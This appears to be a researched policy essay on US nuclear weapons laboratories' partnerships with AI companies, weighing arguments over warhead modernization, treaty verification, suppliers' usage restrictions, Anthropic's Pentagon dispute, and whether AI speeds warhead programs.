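Williams gives more evidence for the argument in his testimony, where he rejects the idea that nonproliferation competes with deterrence. NNSA has removed 7,347 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium or confirmed its disposal, an amount he equates to several hundred nuclear weapons. Its emergency team carried out 80 unclassified operations in 2025. The agency also supplies GPS satellites with sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Williams calls these sensors crucial for both test monitoring and "nuclear warfighting",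 which supports his view that the missions are hard to separate.

NNSA requested $27.4 billion for weapons activities in 2027, while its requests for nonproliferation and counterterrorism add up to about $2.3 billion. OpenAI's description of the laboratories' nuclear work therefore left out most of what NNSA pays for. The difference in funding doesn't refute Williams, since tracking smuggled uranium costs much less than building plutonium factories.

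A more basic problem with Williams's reply is that it doesn't address the critics' objection that new American warheads make it harder to persuade other countries to do without nuclear weapons or to limit the ones they have. He argues that nonproliferation helps deterrence by keeping the bomb from terrorists and hostile states. Removing uranium from foreign reactors may make Americans safer, as NNSA says, but that wouldn't show that the critics are wrong about warheads.

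When an interviewer asked Mason how he reconciled modernization with nonproliferation, he mainly corrected her, saying that the modernization program has not increased the number of American warheads. He added that this might change now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired. A program that replaces old weapons one for one is less threatening than one that adds to them, but Mason didn't say how other countries would see warheads with new capabilities.

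AI could plainly help with the protective work. The Department of Energy's undated overview, *AI*, describes tools that search large amounts of data for signs of illicit nuclear activity. It also states that AI may make it possible to "drastically reduce the time to field a new weapon system". The benefits of detection justify the weapons work only if the laboratories have no practical way to separate the two, and officials haven't tried to show that they don't.

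### Rivals will use AI anyway

Mason gave a more specific version of the competition argument at an OpenAI event with Kim Budil, the director of Livermore. He said analysts could often tell in the past what a country was developing from the research its scientists were doing. If AI lets scientists skip much of that research, he argued, analysts will have fewer signs to go on and the United States is more likely to be surprised. He said in OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026) that the only way he knows to avoid surprise is to push America's own use of AI as hard as possible.

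The audience saw an example in which URSA, an AI system from Los Alamos, searched for a better explosive charge. It surveyed the literature, proposed designs, tested them with a neural network used in place of slower physics simulations, and found charges whose jets penetrated further. The speaker, apparently Mason, suggested that miners might use such a charge, and added, "Given this environment, that's what I'll say that it's for." He said he was fairly sure that other countries were working on the same thing and wouldn't announce it.

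Williams puts more emphasis on catching up. He said in January that earlier administrations had neglected the deterrent while China and Russia were building, as Salem (2026) reported in *Morning Briefing*. He also argues for buying from companies rather than waiting for the government to develop its own tools. According to GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*, he said that all federal spending on AI is a "rounding error" beside what industry spends, so the government can no longer set the pace.

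If China and Russia would use AI in warhead work whatever the United States did, American restraint would not lead them to hold back, and critics could not blame the partnerships for starting a race. That alone would not justify building new American warheads. A faster Chinese design program endangers Americans if it produces weapons that could destroy American forces before they could retaliate, or if it convinces Beijing that it could win a limited war. By Mason's own account of two-sided deterrence, a rival's better warhead changes little as long as enough American weapons would survive an attack. His point about surprise is stronger, because a country can benefit from knowing what AI does for a weapons designer even if it builds nothing. That justifies experiments but does little to justify Williams's production schedule.

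Officials would have to subtract any response by rivals from whatever the United States gained. If a new American warhead led China to build 100 more warheads than it had planned, the new weapon might still be worth having, but Americans would face 100 more warheads, which a later NNSA administrator could cite as a reason to speed up again. Neither critics nor officials need to show that American programs explain all of China's building or none of it. Both need to know how large the response would be, and neither Williams nor Mason offers an estimate.

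Williams said that rivals justify their expansions as reactions to American policy, "but the truth is it's the reverse." Only the United States, Williams argued, took a long break from modernization after the Cold War. This is reasonable evidence that rivals don't merely copy Washington, since they would then have slowed down too, but it is weaker evidence of what they do when Washington speeds up.

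Mason dates the current modernization program to around 2010, when a commitment to modernize the stockpile helped win Senate ratification of New START. He says China had not visibly begun its massive military expansion at that time. The American program was therefore under way before the buildup that officials now give as the reason to accelerate it. This sequence doesn't show that the program caused the buildup, especially since the program began as a plan to replace old weapons without changing their military characteristics.

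Officials also want rivals to pay attention. Williams hopes that new weapons will influence rivals' decisions, and the laboratory directors told the OpenAI audience that impressive science can itself be a deterrent. A government deterred by American laboratories' work might back down without building anything, but it could also build more weapons of its own. Officials haven't explained why they expect only the first response.

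Mason also makes a broader argument about competition that depends less on warheads. He says the deterrent gave the United States and its allies time during the Cold War to pull further ahead in technology each year, until their economies overwhelmed the Soviet Union. Small scientific advantages compound, and he thinks AI could provide them. If so, the country gains at least as much from giving the laboratories AI for fusion or new materials as for weapons design.

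### Access for safety testing

The safety argument is that an AI company can't easily test whether its model gives away nuclear secrets, because most of its staff aren't allowed to know them, while NNSA's experts are. In October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test models for nuclear and radiological risks in classified settings. The next month an official called such testing a "national security imperative", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA now leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

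Anthropic already uses the classifier it developed with NNSA on real conversations with Claude, and early data suggest that it works well. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company offers the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI had also worked with Los Alamos to study whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and it expected the Venado agreement to lead to more safety work, including on nuclear risks.

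Of the four arguments, this one has the clearest evidence of a benefit, but it supports only part of what the companies do. Anthropic and NNSA were testing Claude by November 2024, eight months before Anthropic announced the Livermore subscription, and OpenAI's biological work with Los Alamos came before it put a model on Venado. Experts with clearances can evidently study a model without its maker first supplying it to thousands of laboratory staff or putting it on a weapons computer. A defender could plausibly reply that daily use reveals faults that a short test would miss, but when OpenAI described its safety research with Los Alamos in December 2025, its example was again from biology.

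Budil said at the OpenAI event that the laboratories can help identify bad uses of AI and suggest reasonable precautions, while making sure that nobody restrains it in ways that slow innovation. She also thinks some bad outcomes are inevitable, because many capable models are outside American control.

### From reducing nuclear risk to a new Manhattan Project

OpenAI's public emphasis has shifted since January 2025, when it wrote about preventing nuclear war and promised to review how the laboratories used its models. Its December announcement names all three weapons laboratories and the Venado deployment, but describes the work as support for "complex scientific and national research challenges". It doesn't mention nuclear war or repeat the promise of review. The omission doesn't withdraw the promise, which may still apply to Venado.

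Anthropic also explains its wider work with the Energy Department mainly in terms of science. It suggests that Claude could search 50 years of the department's research for patterns that people missed, and it links scientific progress to America's prosperity and security.

Government officials used more warlike language from the start. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Los Alamos and called AI a second Manhattan Project. He said the laboratories would need to "work at high speed" to win the race, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As 'The Next Manhattan Project'*. In Albuquerque he told reporters that AI would change how countries develop weapons, among other things (Grover 2025). In an opinion piece published that day, included in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear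 Modernization* (2025), he credited the original project with victory in the Second World War and the decades of peace that followed.

Three days later Wright joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at an event where more than 1,000 scientists tried out AI models. Wright again announced a new Manhattan Project, and Representative Chuck Fleischmann spoke of winning the "AI Arms Race". Brockman's statement, in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), was about advancing scientific research and didn't mention weapons.

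For Wright, the comparison to the Manhattan Project mostly meant a fast national effort. The executive order on Genesis uses it in the same way and never mentions nuclear weapons. When NNSA announced in August 2025 that OpenAI's models were running on Venado, its acting administrator, Teresa Robbins, said the agency was using AI to analyze diagnostic data, improve experiments and run its facilities. At the launch of Genesis that November, Williams spoke of stronger deterrents and an "unmatched strategic edge" in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). By the following spring he was using the comparison literally. He wanted NNSA to recover the urgency of its "Manhattan-Project founders" and concentrate on producing weapons.

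Some people at Los Alamos dislike this language. Mike Lang, of its National Security AI Office, told Vox that it was a mistake to treat AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race with China. He admires the Manhattan Project for giving scientists from many fields a common goal.

### Replies to the critics

Williams has responded directly to the charge of an arms race, saying he does "not at all believe" that the country is repeating the buildup of the 1950s and 1960s. In the same speech he promised to deliver weapons at a pace that enemies "cannot hope to match", and said that coming second would mean subjugation or annihilation. He could mean that the United States will compete on speed and variety rather than on huge numbers, which would differ from the early Cold War but would still be a race.

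Mason responds that deterrence need not lead to endless escalation, because the Cold War powers eventually capped their costs through arms control. The expiration of New START weakens that argument, as does his own view that stability among three nuclear powers is an unsolved problem.

Officials have largely conceded the critics' point that the laboratories have moved beyond looking after old weapons. Williams told the symposium that "the era of primarily emphasizing Stockpile Stewardship is over". Mason called this shift, in some sense, an observation of fact. Stewardship meant no new weapons and nothing provocative, he said, whereas Los Alamos is now designing the W93, a new warhead for submarine-launched missiles. This makes it hard for the University of Michigan to reassure its neighbors by describing the planned computing center's nuclear work as stewardship.

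Mason also argues, against those who want to abolish nuclear weapons, that even a disarmed world would need people who understood the danger, because nobody can unlearn how to make the weapons and the first ones took two and a half years with 1940s technology. This is a good reason to keep some weapons scientists, but it is weak support for having them design new warheads.

Laboratory officials give mixed answers to the worry that AI will make mistakes in dangerous work. Mason told the OpenAI audience that his staff don't simply trust simulation results, and that checking against experiments matters even more when nobody understands how an AI model reached its conclusion. Budil agreed that there are good reasons for caution in high-consequence work. But she also said that this cautious culture isn't "fit for purpose" now, and that she wants to push the people doing mission work to adopt AI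 faster than they would choose to.

These statements do not answer the requests for disclosure and independent checks. Williams told the symposium that winning public support might be the most important thing his agency does. He asked his audience to think of creative ways to get the message out, which would add to efforts to persuade the public without disclosing more about the plans that critics say NNSA is hiding. Neither he nor Mason mentions Article VI.

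Disarmament advocates object mainly to the warheads, but officials have more readily answered the fear of a runaway machine, and their replies are fair. Bob Webster, deputy director of weapons at Los Alamos, told Vox that people are wrong to "think we're building Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Mason notes that the laboratories have no part in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

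The companies have not publicly addressed what responsibility they bear if their models help to design a nuclear weapon. They could say, as chip makers might, that they sell a general product and the customer decides how to use it. Budil's account of the relationship makes that argument harder to sustain. She told the OpenAI audience that the laboratories traditionally treated companies as providers of a service or a technology, but now work with the leading AI companies as peers, much as they would with academic partners. She wants staff to move back and forth between the laboratories and the companies, with company employees working inside the laboratories.

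## The case for permitting some uses and barring others

A middle position supports some uses of AI in the weapons laboratories and opposes others. Its supporters accept AI that helps verify arms control agreements, guard nuclear material or keep existing warheads safe. They think the government should keep AI out of the design of new warheads, or at least disclose how designers use it. A company could then help Los Alamos trace smuggled uranium, the sort of work OpenAI stressed when it announced its agreement, without helping to design the new W93 warhead.

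### Who holds this view

Few arms control scholars have made a written case for permitting some uses of AI in these partnerships and barring others. Dylan Spaulding and Stewart Prager, the physicists who worry about the Michigan computing center, distinguish between maintaining old warheads and designing new ones. But they were talking about supercomputers and didn't propose rules for AI. Most AI proposals from arms control specialists concern command and control.

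In July 2026 Nobel laureates and other experts met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear war. Their declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), broadly takes the middle position, promoting AI that improves human well-being and asking for "restraint in its most destabilizing applications". Specifically, the signers want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and they ask nuclear states to stop racing to build weapons, but they don't mention the laboratories or warhead design. This omission is a little surprising because the more than 200 participants included nuclear weapons researchers and AI experts from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

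In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball (2026) of the Arms Control Association proposes that military officials in every nuclear-armed state report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check that they follow good practice. He means the systems that warn of an attack and advise on a response. He doesn't extend the idea to the laboratories, but that would be easy to do by having NNSA report which warhead programs use AI and having an auditor with a security clearance check the reports.

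### How AI could help to verify a treaty

The permissive half of the position has had more attention. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a proposal from Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, describe how the United States and Russia could keep to the limits in New START without letting inspectors onto each other's bases, which Russia opposes. Cold War treaties relied on each side not hiding its weapons from the other's satellites. Morić and Korda want each side to go further and actively help the other's satellites see, an approach they call "cooperative technical means". For bombers it would work like this:

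1. The two governments recommit to New START's limits, which included 1,550 deployed warheads each, and exchange lists of their weapons and where they keep them.
2. Each paints a code on its nuclear bombers that a satellite can read.
3. Radar satellites, which can see at night and through clouds, scan the air bases. An AI algorithm picks out the nuclear bombers and counts them.
4. When the sky clears, the system points a sharper optical satellite at the same bombers to read the codes.
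5. Analysts compare the codes with the lists, and a joint commission deals with anything that doesn't match.

Missiles would require more cooperation. One side would choose a silo and a time, and the other would open the silo door as a satellite passed over. To count warheads, the host would uncover a missile's front section to expose the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. At storage sites, software would compare successive radar images and alert analysts to signs of unusual traffic. Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains across the access roads, because a truck would drag them into a new pattern that radar could detect.

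There is good evidence that satellites can already do much of this. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how researchers outside government found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021 without China's cooperation. In January 2025, years after the last New START inspection, the State Department could still say with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits.

The proposal needs satellites that pass over often enough and take sharp enough images. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, according to an old Sandia estimate that Morić and Korda cite, so any longer gap between passes would give Russia time to load one unseen. The best commercial images they show have a resolution of 30 centimeters. In one of them, the bumps inside a submarine's open missile tubes could be missile canisters or watertight seals. The resolution of government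 satellites is about three times finer.

Even a sharp image can't show whether a reentry vehicle contains a warhead or a decoy, so counting warheads from images gives only an upper limit. A country could also put inflatables or covers in its silos to confuse the other side, and it could probably move a few warheads unnoticed. Morić and Korda accept this but argue that cheating on a scale that mattered would be hard to hide for long. This seems right for a treaty that limits numbers, since neither side would gain much from a handful of extra warheads when each already deploys more than 1,500.

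The political requirement, that states agree to open their missile silos to inspection, is harder to meet. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired.

The technology could also make nuclear war more likely. Russia and China rely heavily on missiles that move by road so that an enemy can't find them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), Ford, a former senior State Department official for arms control, worries that AI could become good enough at spotting patterns to track such missiles, or submarines. A country that thinks its weapons are no longer safe from a first strike may feel pressure to use them early. Ford isn't sure who would gain overall, since both sides' submarines could become easier to find, and finding a missile is only the first step in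 destroying it. Morić and Korda would let launchers remove their markings when they leave base on patrol, so the treaty wouldn't help anyone track them. But a government could still use what it had learned about recognizing launchers to hunt for them elsewhere.

The satellite proposal is a weak argument for the partnerships. Its AI recognizes aircraft and disturbed ground, which takes good image software and a lot of satellite pictures. It isn't obvious why this would require a frontier model on a computer that runs weapons simulations. The case for involving the laboratories is stronger when it comes to checking individual warheads. NNSA had planned to develop more intrusive technology for a treaty to follow New START. One idea was a detector that compares the radiation from an object with a template to confirm that the object is a warhead. Building such a detector requires knowing what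 a warhead looks like from the inside, and most people in the United States with that knowledge work at the weapons laboratories.

The satellite proposal would also not help enforce a ban on AI in warhead design. Morić and Korda reassure governments that a satellite can't reveal a reentry vehicle's dimensions, construction or chemical composition. A country could therefore put a completely new warhead inside an old reentry vehicle without changing the count from space. Checking how designers use AI would require looking inside the laboratories.

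### Where to draw the line

Safety work and design work overlap a great deal. A physicist can use the same simulation code to study a pit that is 40 years old or one that nobody has built yet, so an AI model that helps speed up the code helps with both. The search for a safer high explosive at Los Alamos is another example of the overlap. The overlap doesn't rule out a line between permitted and barred uses, since speed limits also divide a continuum, but it matters a lot where the line goes and who can check it.

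One option is to permit or bar AI by task. The laboratories could use it to study aging plutonium or search for smuggled material, but not to design a new warhead. This targets what critics object to, and it works well for tasks far from weapons physics, such as searching satellite images for an undeclared enrichment plant. It works badly for simulation, where the permitted and forbidden tasks may differ only in the numbers a physicist enters. Whoever decided the hard cases would need a security clearance and a good grasp of warhead design, and so would probably come from one of the laboratories.

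Another option is to set the rule by warhead program. Staff could use commercial models to maintain a warhead already in the stockpile but not to develop the W93. Programs have names, managers and budgets, so an auditor could check which ones were using AI without understanding the physics. This rule would miss work that doesn't belong to a program yet, which may include some of the weapons that Greg Mello heard were in early development. The early stage is also when an AI model that suggests designs might be most useful. Officials could also add new features to an old warhead and call the work a life extension.

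A supplier could also offer its model on unclassified computers and refuse to put it on classified ones. A company can enforce this rule by itself, because the laboratory can't run the model on a classified machine unless someone gives it the weights. At Los Alamos, for example, a company could supply Vision, the planned machine for less sensitive science, but not Mission, the classified one. But much of the work that people who favor permitting some uses would like to encourage is also classified. NNSA's experts can't judge whether a foreign bomb design would work, or whether a chatbot is giving away warhead secrets, without using classified information. The rule would block some of that work, and it wouldn't stop unclassified physics research that later turns out to be useful to a weapons designer.

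A company that mainly wants to stay out of warhead design should probably choose the network rule, because that rule doesn't depend on anyone inside the laboratory reporting honestly. A rule based on program makes more sense for Congress, which can demand records that a supplier can't. It would also suit people who want disclosure rather than a ban. NNSA could tell Congress each year which warhead programs use commercial models and for what purpose, in a classified report if necessary. People could ask for that report without first settling whether the W93 is a good idea.

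### What the companies' rules say

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, forbids customers to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons". It separately bans work on nuclear weapons, including enrichment and "device design". The rules restrict uses of Claude rather than types of business, so a weapons laboratory can be a customer.

If this policy applied in full at Livermore, it would be stricter than the middle position. It would forbid work on a new warhead and also forbid introducing the safer explosive, since that means modifying a weapon. It would allow work on detecting smuggled uranium.

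However, the policy lets Anthropic agree to different terms with some government customers if it judges the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. Its first exceptions, for selected agencies, allowed intelligence analysis of foreign threats but kept the ban on designing or using weapons, according to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*. By 2026 its dispute with the Pentagon was about only two limits, neither of which concerned weapons design. It is unclear whether Livermore has its own exception. When Anthropic advertised Claude's value for nuclear deterrence there, it may have meant work permitted by such an exception, or it may have meant coding and other general work that doesn't count as designing a weapon.

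The policy also depends on Anthropic being able to see what customers do, because a safeguards team watches for violations and can suspend an account. The team couldn't do this in the same way on an air-gapped machine.

After OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, it said the contract protected its red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the statement, quoted in mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won’t let them use*, OpenAI said it was confident because it controls its own safety software, runs the models from the cloud, and keeps cleared staff involved. OpenAI doesn't run the model itself on Venado, so it lacks that protection there.

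### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best evidence so far on whether a supplier can keep a restriction when the government wants it removed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the appeals court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

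Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer, but the Pentagon still had a frontier model. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Pentagon had accepted principles much like the ones Anthropic was defending, so the restrictions may have survived in some form. But a company that refused to help with warhead design should expect a competitor to be ready to replace it, and that competitor might not ask for any restrictions.

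A supplier may know little about how its model is used in classified work, as a dispute over a raid in Venezuela shows. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said an Anthropic executive asked the software company Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with Palantir or the Pentagon. Neither account suggests that Anthropic could see for itself whether Claude had been used. The government later conceded in court that Anthropic has no back door into Claude once it is running in a national security system.

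The courts have disagreed about whether the government may punish a supplier for its restrictions. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing them and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

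The majority's reasoning should worry anyone who hopes that suppliers will restrict the use of their models in warhead design. A model that refuses to help with part of a physicist's job is unreliable in exactly the way the Pentagon complained about. The ruling covers the Pentagon's own systems, and the weapons laboratories belong to the Energy Department, but officials there could make the same argument about their work.

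The effect on the laboratories is less clear. In March, NNSA said publicly only that the Energy Department was reviewing its contracts. FedScoop, which covers government technology, listed the department's national laboratories among the places that might have to remove Claude, and the department didn't reply to its questions. The courts split in April. MeriTalk, another trade publication, explained that Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies during the lawsuits. Lin's August ruling was still in effect after the appeals court's decision in September. The Energy Department therefore seems to have been free to keep Claude at Livermore for most of the year, though it hasn't said whether it did.

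President Trump's order covered all of Anthropic's federal work, even though none of the disputed limits concerned warhead design. That work included a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions, built with NNSA, which is close to an ideal project for someone who wants the laboratories to use AI only for nonproliferation.

A laboratory director who watched this might reasonably decide not to depend on a supplier that can withdraw its model or lose favor in Washington. The obvious precaution is to keep the weights on the laboratory's own machines, as Los Alamos already does with OpenAI's model, or to use models that anyone can download. Either choice would leave the supplier even less able to enforce a limit on using its model for warhead design.

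## Does AI shorten warhead programs?

The argument over suppliers matters less if AI doesn't bring new warheads any sooner. NNSA hopes it will. When the agency asked AI developers for ideas after the Genesis Mission launched, it named "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" as part of the work. AI has already made some engineering at the laboratories much faster, but public schedules show no warhead arriving earlier because of it. For the two warheads that need new plutonium pits, the factories seem to limit the schedule more than the design work does.

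### From requirement to delivery

The Defense Department and NNSA take each warhead through a series of numbered phases. The Los Alamos Study Group quotes NNSA's 2027 budget request on where the current programs stand. In outline, a program runs like this:

1. The military states what it needs, and the laboratories assess concepts that might provide it. Several new weapons are at this point.
2. The laboratories study which options are feasible, settle on one and estimate its cost. The W93 submarine warhead has been here.
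3. In development engineering, they turn the chosen option into a detailed design and test its parts on the ground and in flight. The W87-1, for the Air Force's new Sentinel missile, is in this phase, as is the W80-5, for a sea-launched cruise missile. The W93 should enter it in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.
4. The laboratories certify the design without an explosive test, using evidence that they gather throughout development.
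5. The factories prepare to make the warhead in quantity and complete the "first production unit", the first one fit for the stockpile. NNSA expects to do this in fiscal 2027 with the W80-4, for an air-launched cruise missile.
6. The factories make the rest and deliver them to the military. The B61-13 bomb has reached this point.

Officials mostly describe using AI in concept work and development engineering, where physicists and engineers run simulations and compare designs. The Washington Times (2025) reported that NNSA was using AI in its warhead modernization program, based on Senate testimony by David Beck, who now runs the agency's defense programs.

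For certification and production, officials mostly describe plans. The Department of Energy wants an "AI-integrated Certification Environment" in which staff would make decisions from computer models rather than documents. It also wants a "digital twin", a linked simulation of all the laboratories and factories that would let designers check early whether a plant can make their designs. In factories that handle dangerous materials, AI would draft safety analyses and work plans.

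### What officials say AI has saved

Officials have given figures for some of these uses. The table lists the main ones, including two that the critic Greg Mello recorded at the contractors' summit in January 2026.

| Task | Claimed saving | Compared with | Kind of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing, building and testing the Aires Tide test vehicle | Five months instead of about two years | The normal process | Frontier model, with simulation and 3D printing | Sandia National Laboratories |
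| Developing Aires Tide | Seven times faster | "Traditional manufacturing" | The same | NNSA |
| Warhead design calculations | 20 times faster | Not given | Not given | Mello's notes |
| Designing and developing a new weapon | Two or three times faster (expected) | Not given | Not given | Mello's notes |
| Developing ways to purify plutonium | Days instead of months (target) | Present methods | AI agents, type not given | Department of Energy |
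| Planning and paperwork at hazardous sites | More than 50 percent (target) | Present practice | Language models and agents | Department of Energy |
| Cataloging records of old tests | About 90 percent of the manual effort (target) | Cataloging by hand | Mostly older machine learning | Department of Energy |
| Supplying new weapons to the military | "A fraction" of the time (target) | Traditional programs | A mixture | Department of Energy |

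Only the Aires Tide figures describe finished work with a stated baseline, and they are inconsistent. Sandia's reduction from two years to five months is a little less than a fivefold speedup, while NNSA reports a sevenfold one. NNSA may have been comparing a different part of the job, since it refers to manufacturing while Sandia includes design and testing.

Aires Tide is also the clearest case of a frontier model being used. Two Sandia staff who worked on the project named the model, though Williams did not. SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the tools the team used. This almost certainly means o3, the model that OpenAI installed at Los Alamos.

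Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, told SIGNAL Media that the team connected the AI to its simulation software. An engineer might want a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without letting it overheat during reentry. The AI would run the simulations, compare the results and offer several options. Turner said that engineers would otherwise spend 99 percent of their time setting up such runs. He was surely exaggerating, but setting up simulations by hand does take a lot of time.

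Some of the time saved, however, came from 3D printing. The team printed the 11-foot body as seven nested pieces, all at once, in less than six days. Turner said standard manufacturing would have taken "forever". Neither Sandia nor NNSA has published an estimate of how much of the time saved came from AI and how much from printing. A small team working on the first showpiece of a presidential initiative would probably have moved quickly even with older tools.

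A flight test vehicle is much simpler than a warhead. It needs no pit and no certification that it will explode. Sandia calls Aires Tide a concept demonstrator that was never meant for production. The engineers told SIGNAL Media that one of their main difficulties was getting the sites to communicate and share design files. A warhead program involves the same sites and several more, over many more years, so this difficulty would probably grow.

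Frontier models may account for little of the reported twentyfold gain in design calculations. For years physicists have trained neural networks to approximate slow simulations quickly, so that they can run the full calculation only for promising cases. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says its Vidya project, for example, used machine-learning tools that its scientists had adapted from open-source software.

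A fusion project at Livermore shows how older and newer kinds of AI can work together. It began in 2019, when physicist Jon Belof and his colleagues considered combining AI with the physics of shock waves. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*, they have since added language models that act as semi-autonomous assistants in designing targets for fusion experiments. NNSA's simulation program helps fund the work, and staff from Los Alamos and Sandia take part. Fusion experiments help the laboratories assess warheads, but designing targets faster doesn't put a warhead into service sooner.

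The Genesis entries in the table are targets, and the most important one is the vaguest, since a "fraction" of the traditional time could be nine tenths or one tenth. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that broadly wants Genesis to succeed, argues in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* that the department should define its goals more concretely and give numbers by which others can judge it. It contrasts Genesis's 26 goals with the Manhattan Project's single goal. A useful target for warheads would name a program, the phase that AI should shorten, and the date that NNSA would otherwise expect to meet.

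### Pits and factories

The W87-1 and W93 warheads depend most on new pits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Energy Department to Reshuffle Warhead Budgets* quotes NNSA as saying they are "setting the pace and quantity for pit production now". NNSA wants to make 80 pits a year "as close to 2030 as possible", as Congress has required. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) lists that number alongside the first production units of the W80-4, W87-1 and W93.

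It is nowhere near that rate. The plan since 2018 has been for Los Alamos to make 30 pits a year and a new plant at Savannah River, in South Carolina, to make 50. Liang's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (2026) reports that the Savannah River plant should be finished in September 2035, at a cost of more than $22 billion. Until then Los Alamos will be the only source. In October, NNSA set a cost baseline of $23.5 billion for the plant's main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

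Los Alamos completed its first stockpile-quality W87-1 pit in October 2024, according to Defense Daily. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, has declined to say exactly how many it has made since. Williams told Congress in April that the laboratory had made significant progress but needed "more focused and dramatic actions". A February memo by Beck set a goal of 60 pits a year at Los Alamos by the end of 2028, with the ability to go up to 100. Williams's testimony was less ambitious, or at least less clear, because he spoke of producing "at least 100 pits" by the end of 2028, which sounds like a running total rather than an annual rate.

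The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined why the equipment at Los Alamos is late. According to Liang's summary of its findings, the laboratory had trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. It had also put its resources into finishing the first W87-1 unit by late 2024, which delayed the equipment it needs to make 30 a year. That production rate matters more for the size of the arsenal than finishing the first unit early. Neither problem was caused by a shortage of design calculations.

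Other factories are behind too. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) covers 28 major NNSA construction projects expected to cost a total of more than $30 billion. Overruns and delays have more than doubled since 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). The main building of a new uranium plant at Y-12, a weapons factory in Tennessee, is about six years behind schedule. If the delay grows much longer, NNSA may have to make more of the W93's uranium parts in a Manhattan Project-era building, which could raise the warhead's cost and delay it.

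AI seems able to help with some of the management problems. GAO recommended in 2020 that NNSA draw up a single master schedule for all its plutonium work, and Breaking Defense reported that the agency still hadn't done so. As of April 2026, it also had no estimate of the full cost of restoring pit production that met GAO's standards. Good software could help assemble both, but it couldn't make dozens of contractors supply honest dates, which is probably harder.

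NNSA's budget suggests that its leaders see the same limits. The agency requested $8.8 billion for production facilities in fiscal 2027, 65 percent more than in the regular 2026 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Pits account for $4.9 billion of that, about eight times what Williams said NNSA would spend on AI this year. In his testimony, he called production capacity his highest priority and said the current factories lack the "capability and capacity" for the work.

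The supply of pits limits how many warheads can be built more than it limits when the first one is finished. The W87-1 already has some pits, but NNSA still doesn't expect the first complete warhead until the early 2030s. Development engineering and other components may matter more to that date, so AI could help. Pit supply becomes a severe limit when the military wants hundreds of warheads. For example, 300 pits would take ten years at 30 a year and less than four years at 80.

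The W87-1 also depends on its missile, Sentinel. ExchangeMonitor (2026) reported in July that GAO had found serious cost, schedule and design problems with Sentinel, which the Air Force is restructuring. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads* reports that, in an earlier review of warhead programs, Air Force officials told GAO they expected late hardware to delay flight tests by a year or more. If the laboratories finished the W87-1 early, it might have to wait for Sentinel.

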